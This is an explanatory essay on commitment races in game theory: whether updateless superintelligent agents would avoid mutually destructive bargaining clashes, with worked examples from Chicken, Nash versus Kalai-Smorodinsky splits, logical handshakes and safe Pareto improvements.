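Yudkowsky complains that Soto made updatelessness look like a refusal to learn. This complaint applies most directly to Chicken, where Soto imagines a player rushing to commit before coming across unwelcome information. Yudkowsky thinks an updateless agent never has a reason to avoid information unless it meets someone perverse enough to punish it for having learned something, and that the punisher should lose by doing this.

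Soto accepted this, but replied that the agent still has to use its prior to decide whether its actions will depend on what it learns, and that no rule can settle this for every prior. Agents with different priors may therefore choose policies that clash. Soto had found no convincing argument that most superintelligences would start with beliefs that let them avoid such clashes, and asked Yudkowsky to point to one.

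On this reply, the agent no longer has to hurry, because the policy that is best by a fixed prior stays the same however late the agent works it out. But the drivers can still crash. If both start with *r* = 0.9 and expect to lose by waiting, "go straight whatever I learn" is better by each one's prior than "look first". They could then read each other's code, discover that they are about to crash, and still crash. The information wouldn't harm them, but their policies wouldn't let them use it.

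Real agents' beliefs about mathematics and about each other change as they think, so each agent has to stop at some point and treat the beliefs it has then as its prior. Choosing when to stop is the same problem as choosing *f* in policy selection. Real agents also have a reason to hurry again, because stopping earlier can bring a strategic benefit.

A defender of Yudkowsky's view could answer that no sensible agent would set *r* at 0.9 against a rival that reasons just as it does. That seems right if both know they are alike, but agents with different histories might not know this early enough. Soto also doesn't think greater intelligence would necessarily help. Becoming smarter makes it easier for an agent to beat a human at Go, but not to beat a copy of itself. Smarter agents would likewise find better ways to coordinate, but also better ways to trick one another out of a slightly larger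 share. Coordination might still improve faster, but Soto notes that this is an extra assumption. Soto also accepts that practical measures could conceivably shrink the problem to almost nothing, but isn't that optimistic.

### Making bullying unprofitable

The commenter StrivingForLegibility thought updateless agents could avoid the race by refusing to reward bullies. In Chicken, such an agent would first try to agree on a fair arrangement, such as tossing a coin to decide who goes straight. With the payoffs above, the coin toss is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0 to each driver. If the agent then discovers that the other driver has committed to going straight, it goes straight too with a probability *q* just high enough to make the other regret committing, and otherwise swerves.

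The committed driver now expects (1 − *q*) × 1 + *q* × (−10) = 1 − 11*q*, which is worse than the fair arrangement once *q* is above 1/11, or about 9%. StrivingForLegibility reasons that choosing a decision theory is itself a move in the game. If your theory always swerves for committed opponents, they have a reason to commit and to make sure you know it.

But the policy lowers your payoff when it fails to deter. Swerving for a committed driver gets you −1, while going straight one time in eleven gets you about −1.82 on average. Soto asked why an agent that has already learned that the other is going straight would accept this, unless it valued fairness, or what happens in counterfactual worlds, for its own sake. The opponent might also adopt a higher-level policy of punishing anyone whose idea of fairness is too far from its own. So whether the policy is worth adopting still depends on the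 prior.

With the same payoffs, suppose that among the drivers who would bully someone who always swerves, a fraction *d* would accept the fair arrangement if they expected resistance, while the rest would go straight regardless. Compared with always swerving, resistance gains 1 against the drivers it deters and loses about 0.82 against the others, so it does better on average only if *d* is above 45%. An agent that puts *d* at 60% will resist, and one that puts it at 30% will give in. StrivingForLegibility came to see that Soto was asking for a framework that works whatever prior an agent starts with, not just a well-designed system with good priors.

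### Doubts about a general solution

Yudkowsky had argued something similar in the comments on Kokotajlo's post, saying that commitment races happen only between agents who "act like idiots" when they meet a committed opponent. Kokotajlo agreed that agents that deserve to be called rational would probably cope, but wasn't confident that people would build such agents. He thought developers might give an AGI an off-the-shelf theory such as causal decision theory. Or the AGI might pick up bad ideas early on, while it was still foolish, and already be caught in the race before it could adopt something better.

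In a later comment, Kokotajlo went further and suggested that there may be no simple algorithm in the same family as causal, evidential and updateless decision theory that does well among many different agents that can learn about each other and modify themselves. He thought plenty of ordinary people might do better than the best such algorithm, though he still hoped this was false. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a basic structural problem he didn't know how to resolve, and said he had only been describing properties a solution should have.

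Kokotajlo thought designers should look beyond traditional decision theories. For example, they could build an agent that refuses to do anything it recognises as giving in to exploitation, and that puts off thinking about hostile agents until it understands bargaining better. A commenter objected that aggressors could be just as stubborn about their own demands. Kokotajlo conceded that an agent that never gives in to threats can still be badly hurt by opponents who carry them out. He still expected AI systems to handle these situations better than humans do, but he kept the problem among his top priorities.

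A protocol called Boomerang takes a more practical approach. Agents make their commitments through a shared system that gives them a fixed period to withdraw each one. An agent that commits later can make its final decision depend on what the earlier one does. Boomerang's designer thinks the hardest part would be getting everyone to use the system, since an agent that wants to bind itself immediately could do so elsewhere.

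## Case three: two agents with different ideas of a fair split

The drivers in Chicken are each trying to win, but in an example from Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem*, two AGIs only want to avoid being bullied. They think briefly about game theory, then alter their own code so that they will heavily punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other any demand above the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Many years later they meet, learn about each other and end up at war.

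Both solutions are rules for choosing one deal based on how much each party gains compared with having no deal. The *Nash bargaining solution* is the deal that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains. The *Kalai-Smorodinsky solution* gives each party the same fraction of its largest possible gain, and makes that fraction as large as possible.

Kokotajlo gives no numbers, so suppose that agents A and B both get 0 without a deal. With a deal, A can get any amount *x* up to 1. B can get 1 if *x* is at most 1/2, and 2(1 − *x*) if *x* is larger.

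Up to *x* = 1/2, the product of the gains is *x* × 1, which rises with *x*. Beyond that it is 2*x*(1 − *x*), which falls. The Nash solution is therefore 1/2 for A and 1 for B. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives both agents the same fraction of the most they could get. That maximum is 1 for each, so their payoffs are equal, and setting *x* = 2(1 − *x*) gives 2/3 each. Both deals are Pareto-optimal, meaning that neither agent can do better without the other doing worse. But if A insists on 2/3, B can get at most 2/3, so no deal satisfies both agents if B insists on 1.

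Each agent has a decent argument. If the two were dividing a pie worth 1 in total, both rules would give them half each. This example allows better deals, and the Nash solution gives the whole improvement to B, so A can ask why it gets none of it. B can reply that A's claim rests on deals nobody is proposing. If every deal worth more than 2/3 to A became impossible, the Nash solution would stay the same, but the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would shift to 4/7 for A and 6/7 for B, even though 2/3 each would still be available.

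### Different priors and different veils

Soto thinks this clash is like what happens when updateless agents start with different priors. Suppose that war leaves each agent with −1, and that either agent can avoid war by accepting what the other's rule would give it. A then does better by insisting on 2/3 than by accepting 1/2 if the probability *p* that B gives way satisfies (2/3)*p* − (1 − *p*) > 1/2, so *p* must be above 0.9. B does better by insisting on 1 if it thinks A will give way with a probability above 5/6. If each thinks the other will give way with probability 0.95, both insist and both get −1. Agents can make this mistake without a theory of fairness, and if they are updateless, they keep to their demands after discovering it.

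Demski had made a related point about the "veil of ignorance", an idea from moral philosophy in which people choose rules without knowing which position in society they will occupy. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* describes a UDT agent as coordinating with its other possible selves by stepping behind such a veil. These selves share a prior, so they choose the same policy. Separate agents may not share a prior. Demski asks, "How can everyone step behind the same veil?", since an agent that stays behind its own veil can't check which veil the others are behind.

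In the split above, an agent that thought it was equally likely to be A or B would choose the Nash deal, which averages 3/4 over the two positions. If it thought it was more than twice as likely to be A as B, it would choose the deal that gives A everything.

Demski accepts that people can often be treated as sharing a prior, because they have all dealt with the same reality for a long time and learned a lot about it. But an agent that sets aside what it has learned loses this reason to expect its prior to match anyone else's. He sees some hope in veils that agents construct carefully from what they have learned, which seem more likely to match.

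Open-minded updatelessness would help if one of Kokotajlo's AGIs had never thought of the other's rule. Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, grants this in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), but doesn't think this lack of awareness is the fundamental problem. Even if both agents know both rules, each has a reason not to let its demand depend on the other's. This puts them back in a game of Chicken where both move at once, possibly with different priors.

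One commenter on Soto's post concluded that updatelessness isn't the problem. The commenter argued that people want something from decision theory that it can provide only in very simple situations, such as single-player games, and that they should accept that multiplayer games won't reduce to that case. Soto agreed that the obstacle is game-theoretic interactions, at least as researchers model them, more than a faulty definition of updatelessness.

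If B insists on 1, the best A can do is ask for 1/2, but if B would settle for 2/3, A should ask for 2/3. No single demand is best against both versions of B, whatever theory A follows. Updatelessness therefore doesn't cause the problem, though Soto's title can make it sound that way. This doesn't vindicate the motto, because its supporters expected updatelessness to solve the problem.

### Whether greater intelligence would help

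Yudkowsky expects superintelligences to be smart enough to reach Pareto-optimal deals, or at least to avoid disasters like this war. DiGiovanni quotes a proposal of Yudkowsky's for agents that disagree about fairness. Each agent starts from the deal it considers fair and lists fallbacks in which it accepts less and less for itself, while the other party also gets slightly less each time. The two then take a deal that appears on both lists.

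In the split above, A's list could run from (2/3, 2/3) down to (0.48, 0.63), and B's from (1/2, 1) down to the same point. Each agent would then get slightly less than the other's idea of fairness allows it. So neither gains by having a self-serving idea of fairness, and both do far better than in a war.

DiGiovanni accepts that the procedure works if both agents adopt it, but doubts that they always would. For example, an AI called Clippy might be confident that its rival, Friendly, would back down without a fight. Clippy would then stay out of the procedure, because if it joined, Friendly would have less to fear from a clash and would demand more. Friendly could promise not to raise its demand, but Clippy would have to verify how Friendly would have behaved if Clippy had stayed out, which may be harder than verifying an ordinary commitment.

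*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* has a similar rule for dividing a pie. It argues that there is little time pressure, since an agent can think for as long as it likes provided it commits before reading the other side's commitment. Suppose both sides claim 51%. They take half each, then each destroys whatever the other holds above 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point its own final share falls below 51%. Both end up with 47%, a small loss.

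The author expected superintelligences' claims to match about this closely. If they don't, both sides lose much more. Two claims of 60% leave each side with 20%, and two claims of two-thirds leave nothing. The author later found a more basic flaw. An agent might gain by yielding to any opponent that had bound itself without foreseeing that the agent would yield, in which case binding oneself blindly could be beneficial after all.

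DiGiovanni argues more broadly that skill at other problems may not carry over to bargaining. In a collective action problem, agents agree on the outcome they want and lack only a way to reach it, so better technology can help. In a bargaining problem, they want different outcomes, and the difficulty comes from other agents who may be just as capable. Soto makes the same point with a comparison to playing Go against a copy of yourself. Sharing a decision theory doesn't ensure that agents make matching demands either, because they may still model the situation differently or pay attention to different evidence.

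A commenter asked why people shouldn't leave all this to AI systems, which ought to be good at technical decision theory. DiGiovanni replied that commitment races are subtle and unlike the problems a general intelligence would have practised on. DiGiovanni also shares Kokotajlo's worries about early AGIs, and adds that their developers might already have built bad commitments into them.

But DiGiovanni expects smart agents to generally avoid catastrophic conflict, partly because more agents will accept a fair demand than an unfair one. The objection is to treating this as settled, which seems right because the optimistic arguments mostly describe what agents could do if they all adopted the same good procedure, and the question is how they would come to adopt it.

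### Logical handshakes

Very capable agents might reach a deal through a *logical handshake*, in which each agent models the others and carries out its part of a joint policy if it is confident enough that they will carry out theirs. A similar but simpler example is a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. The program cooperates if the other player's code is identical to its own and otherwise betrays, so two copies of it cooperate.

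A commenter asked Soto what could stop superintelligences from using this procedure. Soto answered that it requires an agent to think about what the others will do, and that agents with some priors would consider this too risky, as in Chicken. For a handshake to work, all the agents must either start out confident enough that the others will do their part, or judge that the possible gain from thinking further is worth the risk of losing bargaining power.

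The joint policy to try is fairly obvious in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in the split above, A would propose 2/3 each and B would propose the Nash deal, so they would also need a way to settle on one proposal. Even so, Soto thinks that handshakes between agents that interact directly might be among the most likely of the good outcomes the post discusses.

### Whether selection favours updateless agents

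Training or a long history of conflict could favour either more or less updateless superintelligences. Soto gives a reason to think updateless agents would do worse. Committing to aggression, as the drivers in Chicken did, is a risky bet on the prior, whereas an updateful agent can always avoid a fight.

Soto compares this to betting. A gambler who maximizes expected wealth stakes everything on any favourable bet, while a *Kelly bettor* stakes the fraction that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. Suppose, for illustration, that a bet at even odds wins 60% of the time, so the Kelly fraction is 20%. After ten bets, the first gambler has on average about 6.2 times the starting sum and the Kelly bettor about 1.5 times. But the first gambler has only a 0.6% chance of winning all ten bets, and otherwise loses everything. Similarly, updateful agents might outlast agents that stake everything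 on their priors.

Soto also gives the opposing argument that updateful agents might lose most of their resources to bullies. It is unclear which effect would dominate in AI training, in conflicts on Earth or in encounters between civilizations. Soto thinks a superintelligence's decision theory might even be "up for grabs", depending on accidents of its training and history.

The analogy with Kelly betting is also weak because it counts against agents that take large risks, and an updateless agent doesn't have to take them. If it cares enough about surviving, it can choose a cautious policy based on its prior. Selection also needs many encounters to have an effect, whereas a single war between superintelligences could be decisive.

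DiGiovanni doubts that selection would favour theories on which agents should pay in bets like Counterfactual Mugging. An agent that follows causal decision theory can get many of the same benefits by making commitments that others can see. It gains nothing from paying in a one-off bet that it had no chance to prepare for. DiGiovanni adds that some algorithms for reinforcement learning, which trains AI systems by trial and error, evidently select for behaviour similar to what causal decision theory recommends.

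### The forecast

Soto's forecast covers four claims:

- Most superintelligences will converge on the same neatly specified level of updatelessness.
- That level will be high.
- They will all be able to step behind approximately the same veil of ignorance and so trade acausally.
- When they interact directly, they will easily reach Pareto-optimal deals from the start, without falling into commitment races.

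Soto says this doesn't look "very likely", meaning a probability above 80%, and personally thinks it is "unlikely", meaning below 50%. It is unclear whether these figures apply to each claim or to all four together. If they apply to all four together, even an optimist could agree, because four independent claims that are each 80% likely have only about a 41% chance of all being true.

The fourth claim matters most for anyone worried about war, and handshakes would help there too, so the 50% figure may understate Soto's confidence in it. Even if the claim is false, war doesn't necessarily follow, since agents that can't coordinate easily might still coordinate with effort. But Soto thinks strong updateless commitments, as people understand them today, would be rather bad news if superintelligences did adopt them, because they would complicate bargaining.

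### Safe Pareto improvements

Soto suggests that if people saw a new AGI about to make a naive commitment, they could teach it something they were already fairly sure was safe to know. The post's example is *safe Pareto improvements*, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them at least as well off, whatever strategies they started with. For instance, two parties that would otherwise fight over a territory could hold a lottery that gives each the same chance of getting it as a war would.

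An ordinary compromise can fail even in Chicken. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) points out that if each driver expects to win, neither will agree to toss a coin. The paper's solution is a "token game". The players first commit to what they will do and pay for each combination of "dare" and "swerve", then write their choices on slips of paper. In the paper's example, the second player can also concede, an option it would never normally choose.

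| What the slips say | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs in the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

In the second row, the second player concedes, which gives the first player 8 and itself 0, and the first player then gives it 3. Every payoff *v* has become 0.5*v* + 2.5, so each player has the same reasons to dare or swerve as before and should play the same way. No outcome is worse for either player, and most are better. A player who expects to win can accept this without giving up that expectation.

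Payments between the drivers wouldn't help in the version of Chicken used earlier, where every outcome except a crash gives the drivers the same total payoff. For games like that one, Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest selling a contract to an outsider. If both slips say "straight", both drivers actually swerve and each pays the outsider 10, which leaves each as badly off as a crash would. An outsider who thinks this has a 5% chance of happening should be willing to pay up to 1 for the contract, and the drivers split the price. The scheme works only if the sale doesn't affect how they play.

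The Center on Long-Term Risk published a research agenda on safe Pareto improvements in April 2026. The main attraction of these improvements is that agents don't have to agree on what is fair. A could keep demanding 2/3 and B could keep demanding 1, as long as both had committed to something less destructive than war if their demands clashed. In the Center's main examples, the agents make the same demands as before, so neither becomes easier to exploit and a clash becomes no more likely.

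One of these examples is a *surrogate goal*. An agent starts to care about something it didn't previously value, so that anyone who wants to threaten the agent will target that instead. The agent gives in to threats exactly as often as before, but if someone carries out the threat, it loses nothing it originally cared about.

However, agents won't necessarily adopt an improvement just because it benefits everyone. There are usually several such improvements, and agents may disagree about which to use. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that when they allowed payments, improvements existed in more of their randomly generated games, but choosing among them tended to be harder. An agent may also demand more once a clash is less harmful, as Clippy feared Friendly would. The Center expects agents to take part only if doing so doesn't encourage the other side to raise its demands, and says that how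 to define this condition is still an open question.

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) give a partial answer in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*. They study agents that act through programs that can read each other's code. If the programs' original plans clash, each program proposes a better outcome, and they adopt it if the proposals match. In one example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting between two people. One slot is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, another is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and a third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants insist on different slots, there is no meeting and both people get 0.

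DiGiovanni and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, such as certainty that nobody will be punished for being willing to renegotiate, each player can do no better than to accept renegotiation at least up to a particular point. At that point, each player gets the lowest payoff it would have in any Pareto-optimal outcome. For the meeting, this is 1 each, which the third slot provides. For the split between A and B, it is 1/2 for A and 0 for B. Both payoffs are better than the −1 each would get from a war, but B gets no more than it would without a deal.

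The Center thinks AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements by default, but that this is arguably not overwhelmingly likely, because the systems or their developers might rule out such improvements by mistake. For example, developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal. Timing may matter too, since surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. An agent in a commitment race could easily make another commitment first.

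The Center has found that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with substantial context. It plans to test when models endorse commitments that would rule out such improvements. As one simple remedy, it suggests that AI companies include good material on the subject in their training data, which is close to what Soto proposed.
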